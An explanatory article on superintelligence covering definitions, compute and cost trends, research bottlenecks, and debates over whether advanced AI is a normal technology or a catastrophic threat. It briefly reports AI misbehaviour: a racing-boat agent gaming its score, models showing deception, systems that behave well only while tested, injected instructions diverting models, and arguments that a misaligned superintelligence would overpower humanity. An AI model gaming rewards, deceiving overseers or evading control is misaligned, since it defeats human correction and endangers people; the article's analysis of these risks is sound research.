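# How superintelligence could change science, the economy and politics, and when those changes become a threat

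## What superintelligence is and how it differs from human labour

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that outperforms large organisations of people across nearly all cognitive work. No such system exists as of December 2026. Many of the largest AI companies aim to build a precursor, artificial general intelligence (AGI), within the next decade. AGI would roughly match a typical person across most cognitive tasks.

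Superintelligence would matter well beyond computing because designing drugs, running firms, writing laws and planning wars all depend on cognitive work. If machines could do that work cheaply and in very large amounts, scientific discovery, economic growth, wages and political power could all change, for better or worse. How much they change depends on what the machines can do, what they cost to run, and what else has to happen before their work has any effect.

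### Definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including wisdom, social ability and scientific creativity. The definition does not specify what the intellect runs on. It excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

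*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, compares ASI with the kind of organisations that Bostrom excluded. It requires an ASI to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As a rough threshold, an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of experts who work on one problem for ten years, and should need at most a tenth of the time. That amounts to at least 100,000 expert-years of work within a single year. The experts in this comparison have only the technology of 2010, because without that limit they could build an ASI to do the work, and no machine could ever pass the test.

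The two definitions can classify the same system differently. A machine somewhat better than the best physicist at physics and the best lawyer at law might meet Bostrom's definition but still be less capable than a large research institute. A million coordinated copies of a human-level AGI might outperform the institute. Genewein and colleagues would count the copies as one ASI, but Bostrom's definition would require them to form an intellect. Comparing AI with organisations is more useful for questions about economies and governments, because firms, laboratories and ministries already do most of the work that superintelligence would take over. Both definitions exclude narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes far better than people can but does nothing else.

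Other authors define these terms differently, which makes forecasts hard to compare. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reserves "AGI" for AI that outperforms at least 90% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, a much higher bar than matching the typical person. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes superintelligence partly in economic terms, as cheap machines that could substitute for almost all human labour, except where customers specifically want a person to have done the work.

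The United States government now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order reuses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) concluded in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that the order changes the vocabulary but not the range of technologies under federal law. A White House document about "Super Intelligence" may therefore have nothing to do with ASI.

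### AI as a form of labour

An employer who wants a second human expert has to find one or wait years while somebody trains, but developers can copy an AI expert. They can duplicate the system's memory as well as its program, so the copy starts with everything the original had learned. They can train one instance into a specialist, run thousands of copies for an afternoon, and then halt them without losing anything. Training the original may be very expensive, but the only cost of each additional copy is the computing power it runs on.

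With more computing power, operators can also make an AI system run a single chain of reasoning faster or explore many at once. Both have diminishing returns, but neither is possible with a human brain, however much one spends. Today's language models already take in several books in seconds.

Copies of an AI system can also pool what they learn. People pass on experience through speech and writing, which lose most of it. AI systems can store the full record of a task and replay it to other systems, and identical copies can exchange the numerical adjustments that learning makes to a model. However, Genewein and colleagues caution that watching a record of another's decisions is sometimes not enough to learn how to decide well. Copies of one model also lack the variety of skills and viewpoints that benefits human organisations, and it is an open question how much near-identical systems gain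 from working together.

For economics, the most important difference may be that the supply of AI labour can grow quickly, while the number of human workers changes over generations. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the growth of worldwide research effort at under 5% a year, and estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people. Because AI's total started from almost nothing, these growth rates are little guide to who does most of the work today, but they do show why the balance could shift quickly. Genewein and colleagues give the example of chip-making, where keeping up the historical pace of improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Recruiting and educating those people took decades. A company could run 20 times as many copies of an artificial researcher within hours by taking computers off other jobs,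 or within weeks by installing new ones.

Chips and electricity still limit the supply of AI labour. Digital computers may also use more energy than an analogue system such as a brain to do the same thinking.

### Effective compute and the cost of a workload

Researchers track the growth of this supply using effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Genewein and colleagues base their estimate on three trends of the past decade or longer. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing as the year before, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and algorithms become about three times as efficient, so the same performance takes about a third of the computing.

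1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this growth down to tenfold a year. After ten years, effective compute would be ten billion times greater, so for every copy of an AI system that somebody can run today, there could be more copies than people on Earth.

That last figure is doubtful. Spending that grows 2.5-fold each year is about 9,500 times larger after ten years. An industry that started at 20 billion dollars a year, far less than AI companies spend now, would be spending more than today's world output before the decade was over. Hardware investment has to slow down well before then, unless AI makes the economy enormously bigger.

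Genewein and colleagues also work out a case that does not depend on investment. Extra money buys more machines, but only better hardware and algorithms make a given job cheaper. Yearly gains of 1.5× in hardware and 3× in algorithms multiply to 4.5×, which the researchers round down to a fourfold fall in cost each year. The table shows how the price of a job that costs one billion dollars today would fall at that rate, and at a more pessimistic rate of halving each year.

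| Years from now | Cost falls fourfold a year | Cost halves each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2 | $62.5 million | $250 million |
| 4 | $3.9 million | $62.5 million |
| 6 | $244,000 | $15.6 million |
| 8 | $15,000 | $3.9 million |
| 10 | $950 | $980,000 |

At the fourfold rate, a job that only a government or a giant company can afford today becomes affordable for a small firm in six years and for a household in ten. At the slower rate, it becomes affordable for a mid-sized company in ten years. Prices have recently fallen faster than the rate in either column. Studies that Genewein and colleagues cite found that the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023. Part of that fall came from price competition, which cannot continue indefinitely.

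MacAskill and Moorhouse also arrive at growth of more than tenfold a year, from a 4.5-fold rise in the computing used to train leading models and a threefold gain from better algorithms. They add another threefold gain for improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools, which brings the total above thirty. The two papers' agreement on tenfold is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely heavily on estimates by the same research group, Epoch AI. The growth rate of training compute is also uncertain. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for 2022 to 2024 ran from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year.

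Cheaper computing might not mean cheaper results, however. The most useful work may keep moving to larger and more expensive models, particularly where there is an opponent. If attackers can afford better AI, the defenders of a computer network need better AI too. Companies may also spend much of the new capacity on research instead of on serving customers. Finally, effective compute is an input, and if each further step in ability takes ten times as much of it, then tenfold growth every year produces steady progress rather than an explosion.

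### What AI can do in December 2026

The falling costs apply first to tasks AI can already do. AI systems have proved open mathematical conjectures. Genewein and colleagues also list a run that translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language into another in under two weeks, and one that found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. Groups of AI agents, which are systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, propose and rank new medical uses for existing drugs.

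AI models' weaknesses differ from those of a human beginner. A model's internal settings normally don't change after training, so it does not build up skill on the job as an employee does, though it can keep notes and look things up. Models still have trouble with very long tasks and robust planning. They sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, and instructions hidden in a document can divert them from their task. All of these problems have eased with successive generations. Nonetheless, Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the standard approach of recent years, without additions, is not enough to reach even AGI.

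Present systems are far better than most people at some tasks and worse at others. A large economic change could come before ASI. Even if the most advanced systems stopped improving tomorrow, falling costs could still make today's abilities cheap enough to use almost everywhere. Genewein and colleagues call this prospect "cognitive industrialization".

### From AGI to ASI

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which could run in parallel and reinforce each other:

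- Developers could keep scaling up computing power, models and data.
- Researchers could find a fundamentally different kind of algorithm that gets more out of the same resources.
- Many AGI systems could work together as a group that is far more capable than any of its members.
- AI could take over more and more of the research that improves AI.

Only scaling has a long enough record for anyone to extrapolate from it.

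They also list what could slow progress. Developers may run out of good training data, although AI systems can generate some of their own through simulation and practice. The money, chips and energy needed for scaling may grow faster than the returns. Large neural networks, the technology behind today's models, may be the wrong basis for general intelligence. Research may get harder as scientists use up the easy ideas. Systems that learn from human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. Developers may lack reliable ways to test systems that are better than the people testing them, and without good tests they cannot tell real improvement from apparent improvement. Governments or the public may also decide to slow things down after an accident or political misuse of AI.

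Genewein and colleagues do not know which of these would only delay ASI and which could stop it for years, and nobody else has shown this either.

### Bottlenecks and substitution

Even very capable AI speeds up only the steps it can perform. A necessary step that does not speed up is called a bottleneck, and it limits how much faster the whole process can go. Suppose a project takes ten months, eight of analysis and two of waiting for cells to grow in a laboratory. AI that does the analysis a hundred times faster cuts the project to a little over two months, which is not quite five times faster. Doing the analysis a million times faster would barely help, because the cells would still take two months to grow.

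That example is an extreme case, since no amount of analysis replaces any of the waiting. People can often trade one input for another. Better analysis, for example, might show that half of the experiments are unnecessary. Economists measure how easily more of one input can make up for less of another with the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which users change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The elasticity is zero when the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and it is higher when one can more easily replace the other.

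Small differences in this number have very large effects. Take a standard textbook production formula in which thinking and physical work start out equally important, and let AI multiply the amount of thinking by 1,000 while physical work stays the same:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output grows by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | just under 2 |
| 1 | about 32 |
| 2 | about 266 |

If the elasticity of substitution is below one, the scarce input limits output. At 0.5, for example, even infinite thinking would only double it. There is no such ceiling at one or above. Much of the disagreement between people who expect AI to transform the economy and people who expect a modest boost is about which row of this table is closest to reality, and for how long.

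The answer can also change over time. When a few tasks that only people can do hold up everything else, those tasks become valuable, and companies have a strong reason to automate them or reorganise production around them. Genewein and colleagues expect companies to face this pressure, but it will not shorten the two months in the laboratory unless somebody finds a way to do without the cells.

### Limits that remain for an ASI

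An ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Its signals could not travel faster than light, and its factories would take time, energy and materials to build. Where simulations are not accurate enough, as with living organisms, the weather or whole societies, it would have to run experiments and wait for the results. It may still be unable to predict an epidemic or an election, because some facts are missing from every database and measurements have finite precision. Some mathematical problems have no general method of solution, and others appear to need impossible amounts of computing in the worst case, though good approximations often exist.

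A superintelligence would face opponents who respond to what it does, which can make an otherwise overwhelming advantage much smaller. People own land and mines, keep secrets, pass laws, refuse to sell, and change their plans once they see what a rival is doing. Other AI systems may be nearly as capable.

None of this shows how capable an ASI could become. Genewein and colleagues point out that the known limits are too general to settle whether an ASI could cure ageing, simulate a human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

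## What separates a transformation from a threat

How much a change reorganises society is separate from how much harm it does. A cure for ageing and a dictatorship that nobody could remove would both be enormous changes. History has examples of every combination of scale and harm.

Electrification was a large and mostly beneficial change to how factories, homes and cities worked, and few people would want to go back. Soviet collectivisation was also a large change. Between 1929 and 1933, Stalin's government forced most peasants to give up their land to collective farms, and the famine that followed killed more than five million people.

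The British Post Office made a small change in 1999, when it began installing an accounting program called Horizon in its branches. The economy carried on as before, but Horizon showed shortfalls that did not exist, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of branch managers of theft and fraud. Leaded petrol also did harm without visible disruption. Refiners began adding lead in the 1920s, which made engines run better, and for decades few drivers had reason to suspect that the exhaust was damaging children's brains.

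Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, call the question of whether AGI will transform society "analytically prior" to whether the transformation will help or harm. That is true of harms that come from the transformation itself. But Horizon did harm without transforming society, so people who doubt that AI will ever be transformative still have reason to ask what damage it does.

### Definitions and baselines

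In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. His definition, now the usual one, covers only the size of the change. It doesn't require superintelligence, since many narrower systems could together cause a transition that large.

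A threat is a prospect of serious harm, and harm means ending up worse off than under some baseline. The choice of baseline can determine whether a change counts as a harm or a benefit. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $40,000 today and in ten years would earn $48,000 without advanced AI but $44,000 with it. She would then be earning $4,000 more than today but $4,000 less than she would have without AI. Conversely, if AI helps doctors limit a new pandemic to 200,000 deaths instead of a million, the world is worse off than before the pandemic, but AI has saved 800,000 lives.

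Comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened is the better way to work out what AI caused. Nobody can observe that alternative, though, and a world without AI is rarely the only one to consider. A government may be choosing between fast and slow development, or between different owners for the same technology. It also has to count the side effects. RAND, a research organisation, treats the value of AI to a country as the benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and wider disruption.

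Bostrom introduced the most influential definition of existential risk in 2002. He defines an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. The philosopher Toby Ord shortened this in *The Precipice* (2020) to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Under both definitions, a worldwide tyranny that could never end would be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people lived under it.

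Bostrom also sorts risks by scope, from one person to all future generations, and by severity, from barely noticeable to "crushing". Existential risks have the widest scope and the greatest severity. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a disaster "catastrophic", a level below existential, if it affects roughly 10% or more of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. The Black Death, which killed about a third of Europe's population, was catastrophic but not existential.

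These definitions contain a value judgement. Two people could agree on every fact about a future in which humanity lives comfortably on one planet for a million years and attempts nothing else, yet disagree about whether humanity had lost its potential.

### Four questions about a change

Most changes fall somewhere between an improvement and an existential catastrophe. Four questions help to place a change in that range, though each has hard cases: do the losers share in the gains, can anyone undo the change, do the people affected keep a say in it, and do they have time to adjust?

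Suppose AI translation costs 100,000 translators $20,000 a year each, or $2 billion in total, and saves their customers $5 billion. This isn't what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It does pass the weaker Kaldor-Hicks test, under which the winners must gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still be better off. The customers could pay the full $2 billion and keep $3 billion. But a change can pass this test even if the winners pay nothing, in which case the translators are left poorer. Insisting on Pareto improvements would rule out nearly every useful invention, because somebody usually earned a living from whatever it replaced. In practice, it matters whether anyone can and will compensate the losers. If the translators live in Egypt and the customers in Germany, neither government can easily tax the customers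 to support the translators.

Irreversibility makes mistakes worse, but it isn't a harm in itself. The eradication of smallpox, for example, is permanent and welcome. A harder case is the release of a powerful model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once people have downloaded them, no company or government can take them all back. That protects users from a monopolist who might cut them off, but it also means nobody can recall a model that turns out to help people make biological weapons. Whether to publish the weights therefore depends on whether it would be worse to release a dangerous model or to leave users dependent on a monopolist.

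People can live well and still lose their say in how they are governed. An AI system might run a country more competently than any cabinet, with rising incomes and contented citizens, yet no vote could remove or redirect it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts a permanent loss of this kind, on the scale of humanity, as an existential outcome even if everybody survives and prospers. It does not count delegation alone. Voters don't set interest rates today, but parliaments can change a central bank's instructions or replace its governors. Whether delegation is a threat depends on whether people could still change the arrangement in practice. They could not if everyone who knew how to do the work had retired.

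*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a thought experiment to show how faster change leaves people less time to adjust. If a century of history had run ten times faster while human thought and institutional schedules kept their usual pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. It would have been as if everybody were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If everything had sped up equally, including people's thinking, nothing would have been different. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

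Slow decisions harm people too. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. They worry that people will make worse decisions when they have less time, but they do not claim that faster progress is worse overall. They think AI advisers could make up part of the loss.

### The test of early industrial Britain

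Britain's industrial revolution shows that the gains from a transformation can take decades to reach workers. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose only 12%. He called this period "Engels' pause". Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose 90% and real wages 123%. Historians dispute the exact figures because early records of prices and wages are patchy, but most accept that wages lagged well behind output for decades.

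Some workers did far worse than average. Hand-loom weavers' earnings fell by more than half as their numbers grew and power looms spread, and they received almost nothing from the people who gained. They also had little say, because few workers could vote before 1867 and Parliament banned trade unions from 1799 to 1824. Wages in general began to catch up around 1840, when a weaver who had started work at 15 in 1800 was 55.

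Whether industrialisation harmed workers also depends on the baseline. The average worker in 1840 was slightly better off than in 1780. Without industrialisation he might have been considerably worse off, because England's population had roughly doubled and more people would have had to live off the same land. So industrialisation may not have harmed the average worker, even though he got a small share of the gains. The weavers, however, were worse off than they had been before, and very likely worse off than if the power loom had been introduced more slowly.

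Britain kept the technology but changed the laws around it. Parliament limited working hours, legalized unions and eventually extended the vote. Workers could put pressure on employers by striking because employers still needed them. If AI could do almost all work, workers would lose much of that leverage, so the recovery in wages after 1840 is weak evidence that wages would recover again.

### Misuse, malfunction and systems that work as intended

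Different kinds of harm need different remedies. Misuse occurs when someone uses a working system to hurt others, as when a fraudster has a language model write personalised emails that trick employees into revealing their passwords. A malfunction is a failure nobody wanted, like Horizon's false shortfalls. Misalignment is a related problem in which the system pursues an aim its makers did not intend. For example, one AI agent learned to steer a racing boat in circles because hitting the same targets repeatedly scored more points than finishing the race.

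The third kind of harm comes from systems that do exactly what their owners want. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes Amazon warehouses where handheld devices set workers' routes, monitor their breaks and trigger the dismissal of those who fall behind. Better engineering would not help these workers, and a more accurate device might make their day harder. Because the harm comes from the owner's aim, the remedy has to come from bargaining or law.

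Real cases often mix these causes. Horizon's errors ruined lives because Post Office managers went on prosecuting people instead of questioning the program.

### Why speed and concentration do not establish catastrophe

In the 1880s Standard Oil controlled about 90% of American oil refining, an extreme concentration of economic power, but the Supreme Court broke the company up in 1911. The court could do this because the company did not control the judges, the police or the voters. An AI company with 90% of the world's computing power might be far more dangerous. But anyone who argues that it would cause an existential catastrophe has to explain why courts, rivals, armies and its own employees would all fail to stop it, and why nobody could repair the damage later.

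Sienicki and Sienicki set out this requirement as a chain. A hazardous process must have serious effects in the world, those effects must spread, and intervention, preservation and recovery must all fail. Each step needs its own evidence. Showing that AI could cause a financial collapse, for example, does not show that it could kill everyone, because people live in many places and adapt in different ways.

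They apply the same reasoning to speed. If AI capabilities grow faster than people's ability to control them, the gap between the two widens. Control may still be adequate if it started with a large margin, and a gap that never changes may have been unsafe from the start. A fast change becomes catastrophic only if it outruns every process that could correct it. Chains like theirs can also make a danger look smaller than it is, because blocking one route leaves the others open.

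The wider debate often treats these steps as one. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) divides what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after that. All three are about the size and speed of the change, so someone could accept them all and still expect a golden age.

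### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of that picture. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but remained under human control. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Better AI methods affect the economy only after companies have built products and people have reorganised their work around them. Electric dynamos were in use for nearly forty years before they showed up in productivity figures, because factories had to change their whole layout first.
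2. Harm depends on power, meaning the ability to change the world, and a capable system gets only as much power as people give it.
3. People can control AI without making its aims match their own. They can monitor it, restrict its access, and build in fail-safes, as engineers do with other hazardous systems.
4. Organisations try out systems on minor tasks before trusting them with major ones, so a system that badly misreads instructions will fail early.
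5. Defences such as secure networks and screening of DNA orders work against malicious people and misaligned AI alike.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero. They give more weight to inequality, job losses, surveillance and concentrated power. They favour resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks, over restricting who can have powerful AI, because restrictions would concentrate power. They concede that making AI widely available could backfire if uncontrollable superintelligence turned out to be possible. Their analysis leaves out military AI, a large omission for any claim about catastrophe.

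The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence, disputes nearly every step of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its members reject the claims that adoption will be slow, that AI can be controlled without alignment, and that "speculative" risks can be set aside. The premise about early failure is particularly open to the objection that small trials catch a clumsy system but may miss one that behaves well because it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider it an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to detect lies. Nobody has yet shown whether detection will keep up with more capable models.

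Slow adoption also offers no protection against criminals, who don't have to retrain a workforce or wait for regulators. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge this. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps defenders more than attackers, and on governments paying for defences, which they admit governments have been reluctant to do.

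### What progress in 2026 shows

The normal-technology view is consistent with AI producing mathematical proofs and writing nearly all the code at many companies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect even fast progress to have slow effects. In a September 2026 post, Narayanan observed that companies where AI writes almost all the code still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. The wider economy also looks ordinary. Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 essay cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who found that the United States had average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

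These figures are weaker support than they appear, because people who expect a sudden transformation also expect a fairly normal economy until shortly before it. Better evidence would come from cases where the two sides predict different things. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Very fast adoption of unsupervised AI in high-stakes work would also be evidence against their view.

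Some of their supporting claims already look less secure. In 2025 they expected AI to far outperform people in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, but research mathematics may now need to be counted among them. They also thought that AI research was nowhere near recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic, which had commissioned the assessment, removed the evidence that METR found most useful from the published version shortly before selling shares to the public. Even if the estimate is right, faster progress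 in the laboratory doesn't remove the obstacles elsewhere.

The position has become more conditional. The 2025 guide said the thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. In his September post he goes further, saying that human control could break down in a fully closed loop, with no people involved, and he suggests regulating that loop directly. He still believes outside bottlenecks would prevent such a loop from producing superintelligence, so the concession affects his case on safety more than his case on the economy.

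### Catastrophe by default

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, expect the opposite outcome. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues roughly as follows:

1. Developers train AI systems without designing their inner workings, and cannot choose or check what a system ends up wanting.
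2. Training for success at difficult tasks produces systems that pursue goals, and those goals will match the intended ones only loosely.
3. Hardly any such goals would be best served by keeping people alive, since people use resources and could build a rival AI.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
5. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one to try again.

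They conclude that a superintelligence built by anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international ban. Unlike arguments from speed or concentration alone, theirs includes a reason why correction fails. But it needs all five premises, and the evidence for them is uneven. Developers' poor understanding of their models is well documented, and the racing boat is a small example of an AI pursuing an unintended goal. Neither is much evidence about what a superintelligence would want or whether it would win.

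Narayanan and Kapoor would deny that a very capable system must become powerful. Others argue that a goal that only loosely matches the intended one might still include enough concern for people, or that developers will get many tries as systems gradually improve. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that every earlier try involves a system too weak to take over, so success with those systems cannot prove that the method will work on one that could. This is a serious reason for caution, but it doesn't make failure close to certain, because engineers often, though not always, extrapolate successfully to conditions they have not tested.

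### Superintelligence as a story that serves the companies

O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks the debate focuses on the wrong threat. He is worried that a few companies are already making decisions that belong to the public, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. He points out that the loudest warnings come from people who are building the technology. In his view, warning of extinction lets them present themselves as indispensable guardians and so justify huge investments and little outside control. It also draws public attention away from warehouse workers and surveillance and toward machines that do not exist. When these machines are described as inevitable, people stop asking whether anyone should build them.

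O'Sullivan's evidence is strongest on incentives. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and he soon returned to OpenAI. O'Sullivan takes this to show that commercial interests prevail when they conflict with the mission. He also notes that people have been predicting human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-twentieth century.

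A warning can be self-serving and still be correct. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, accept that the industry's leaders may have selfish reasons but think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Not all the warnings help the companies. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in the month he signed a public statement on the risk of extinction, and the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would end the companies' main project. The long record of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust confident dates, though that record carries less weight now that AI does work it could not do a few years ago.

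O'Sullivan does not claim to have shown that superintelligence is impossible. He credits its theorists with clarifying questions of control, and writes that nobody yet understands what kind of systems the companies are building. There is reason for concern about the companies whether or not they can build superintelligence. The computer scientist Cal Newport is certain that today's laboratories cannot, but his *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) argues that the attempt is itself dangerous. If they can, O'Sullivan's question of who gets to decide becomes more urgent, because the owners would control something far more powerful than a warehouse scheduling system.

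## How automated research speeds up discovery, and what holds it back

The owners of a superintelligence would gain much of their power from its discoveries, such as new medicines, materials and weapons. The pace of discovery would depend on more than its intelligence, because research also involves growing cells, building instruments and waiting for patients to respond to treatment.

### From question to use

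Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how he compared his own choices with those of Co-Scientist, an AI agent that generates hypotheses, criticises them and ranks them. Peltz picked two drugs, drawing on the literature and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped. Two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked the scarring and helped the cells regenerate.

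AI did only one step of this work, when Co-Scientist shortened the search for a hypothesis. Peltz had chosen the question himself, and the liver cells took as long to respond as they would have if a person had proposed the drug. Verification had hardly started, since a drug that works on cells in a dish may not help a patient, and may even harm one. The treatment would also need clinical trials, a regulator's approval and doctors willing to prescribe it before anyone could use it.

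A second case shows that the time saved is easy to overstate. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how some drug-resistant bacteria spread between species. When he described the problem to Co-Scientist, it returned five possible explanations within two days, and the top one matched his unpublished result. Starting with that list could have saved him years, but he would still have had to test the explanations. He recognised the right one only because his laboratory had already done the experiments.

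AI is less reliable at choosing questions. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes letting Anthropic's Claude look for problems suited to its abilities. It found links between calculations in physics and a dozen other fields, including ecology and population genetics. Many of the links were correct but unremarkable until experts in those fields steered the work toward questions they cared about. But AI can be very fast once somebody has posed a precise question. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, the science writer Matt von Hippel (2026) recounts challenging AI companies to complete an enormous calculation in theoretical particle physics, his former field. Claude finished it a month later.

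### The idea production function

Economists describe research as a whole with an idea production function, an equation that relates the growth of knowledge to research effort and to what is already known. A common version is:

growth rate of knowledge = θ × S^λ ÷ A^β

S is research effort, A is existing knowledge, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up the growth of knowledge. If λ is one, twice as many researchers make knowledge grow twice as fast. If it is below one, the gain is smaller because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep knowledge growing at the same rate forever. If it is above zero, research effort has to keep rising to prevent a slowdown.

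*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, found strong evidence of a slowdown. They estimated that research effort in the United States had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had slowed. Research productivity, the growth that each unit of effort produces, had fallen by a factor of 41, or by half about every 13 years. They also found declines in farming, medicine and chip-making. If λ is one, their national figures imply that β is about three. However, they measured knowledge by the economy's output per unit of labour and capital, which misses discoveries not yet turned into products.

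AI could raise research effort far faster than universities can train people. Suppose knowledge is growing by 1% a year when AI suddenly multiplies research effort by 100, after which effort stays constant. With λ at one and β at three, the equation gives:

| Years after the increase | Knowledge without the increase | Knowledge with the increase | Yearly growth rate with the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
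| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.6 | 25% |
| 10 | 1.09 | 3.1 | 3.2% |
| 50 | 1.36 | 5.3 | 0.7% |

Knowledge triples in under nine years, which would take over a century at a steady 1% a year. But the burst fades, and after fifty years growth is slower than it was at the start. To sustain rapid growth, the supply of artificial researchers would have to keep growing. If it doubled every year, knowledge would eventually grow by about 26% a year. (With β at three, the cube of knowledge has to double each year to keep pace with effort, and the cube root of two is 1.26.)

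Real gains could be much smaller. Thousands of copies of one model might pursue the same ideas, which would mean a low λ. The blog post *Does AI speed up research?* argues that even among people, doubling the number of researchers doesn't double their output, because researchers differ so much in how well they choose promising questions. The equation also combines all research inputs into a single quantity, effort, but a hundred times more artificial researchers would not bring a hundred times more microscopes or patients.

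### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a bottleneck limits a speed-up. If a project needs 60 days of reading, planning and analysis and 40 days in the laboratory, AI that does the first part 100 times faster cuts the total from 100 days to 40.6, which makes the whole project only about 2.5 times faster.

The share of work that stays slow therefore matters more than the speed of the AI. If laboratory work took only 10 of the 100 days, the same AI would make the project about nine times faster.

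This calculation covers a single project, but a whole field can speed up more. Ten laboratories working in parallel produce ten results in the same 40 days. Money can fix a shortage of laboratories, but more laboratories do not help when an experiment takes years or when each result determines what the next experiment should be.

### Mathematics, where computers check the answer

Mathematicians need almost no physical experiments, and computers can check much of their work. Someone writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. A person still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original question, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Automatic checking also helps AI find proofs, because a system can fail and correct itself thousands of times without a human reading each attempt.

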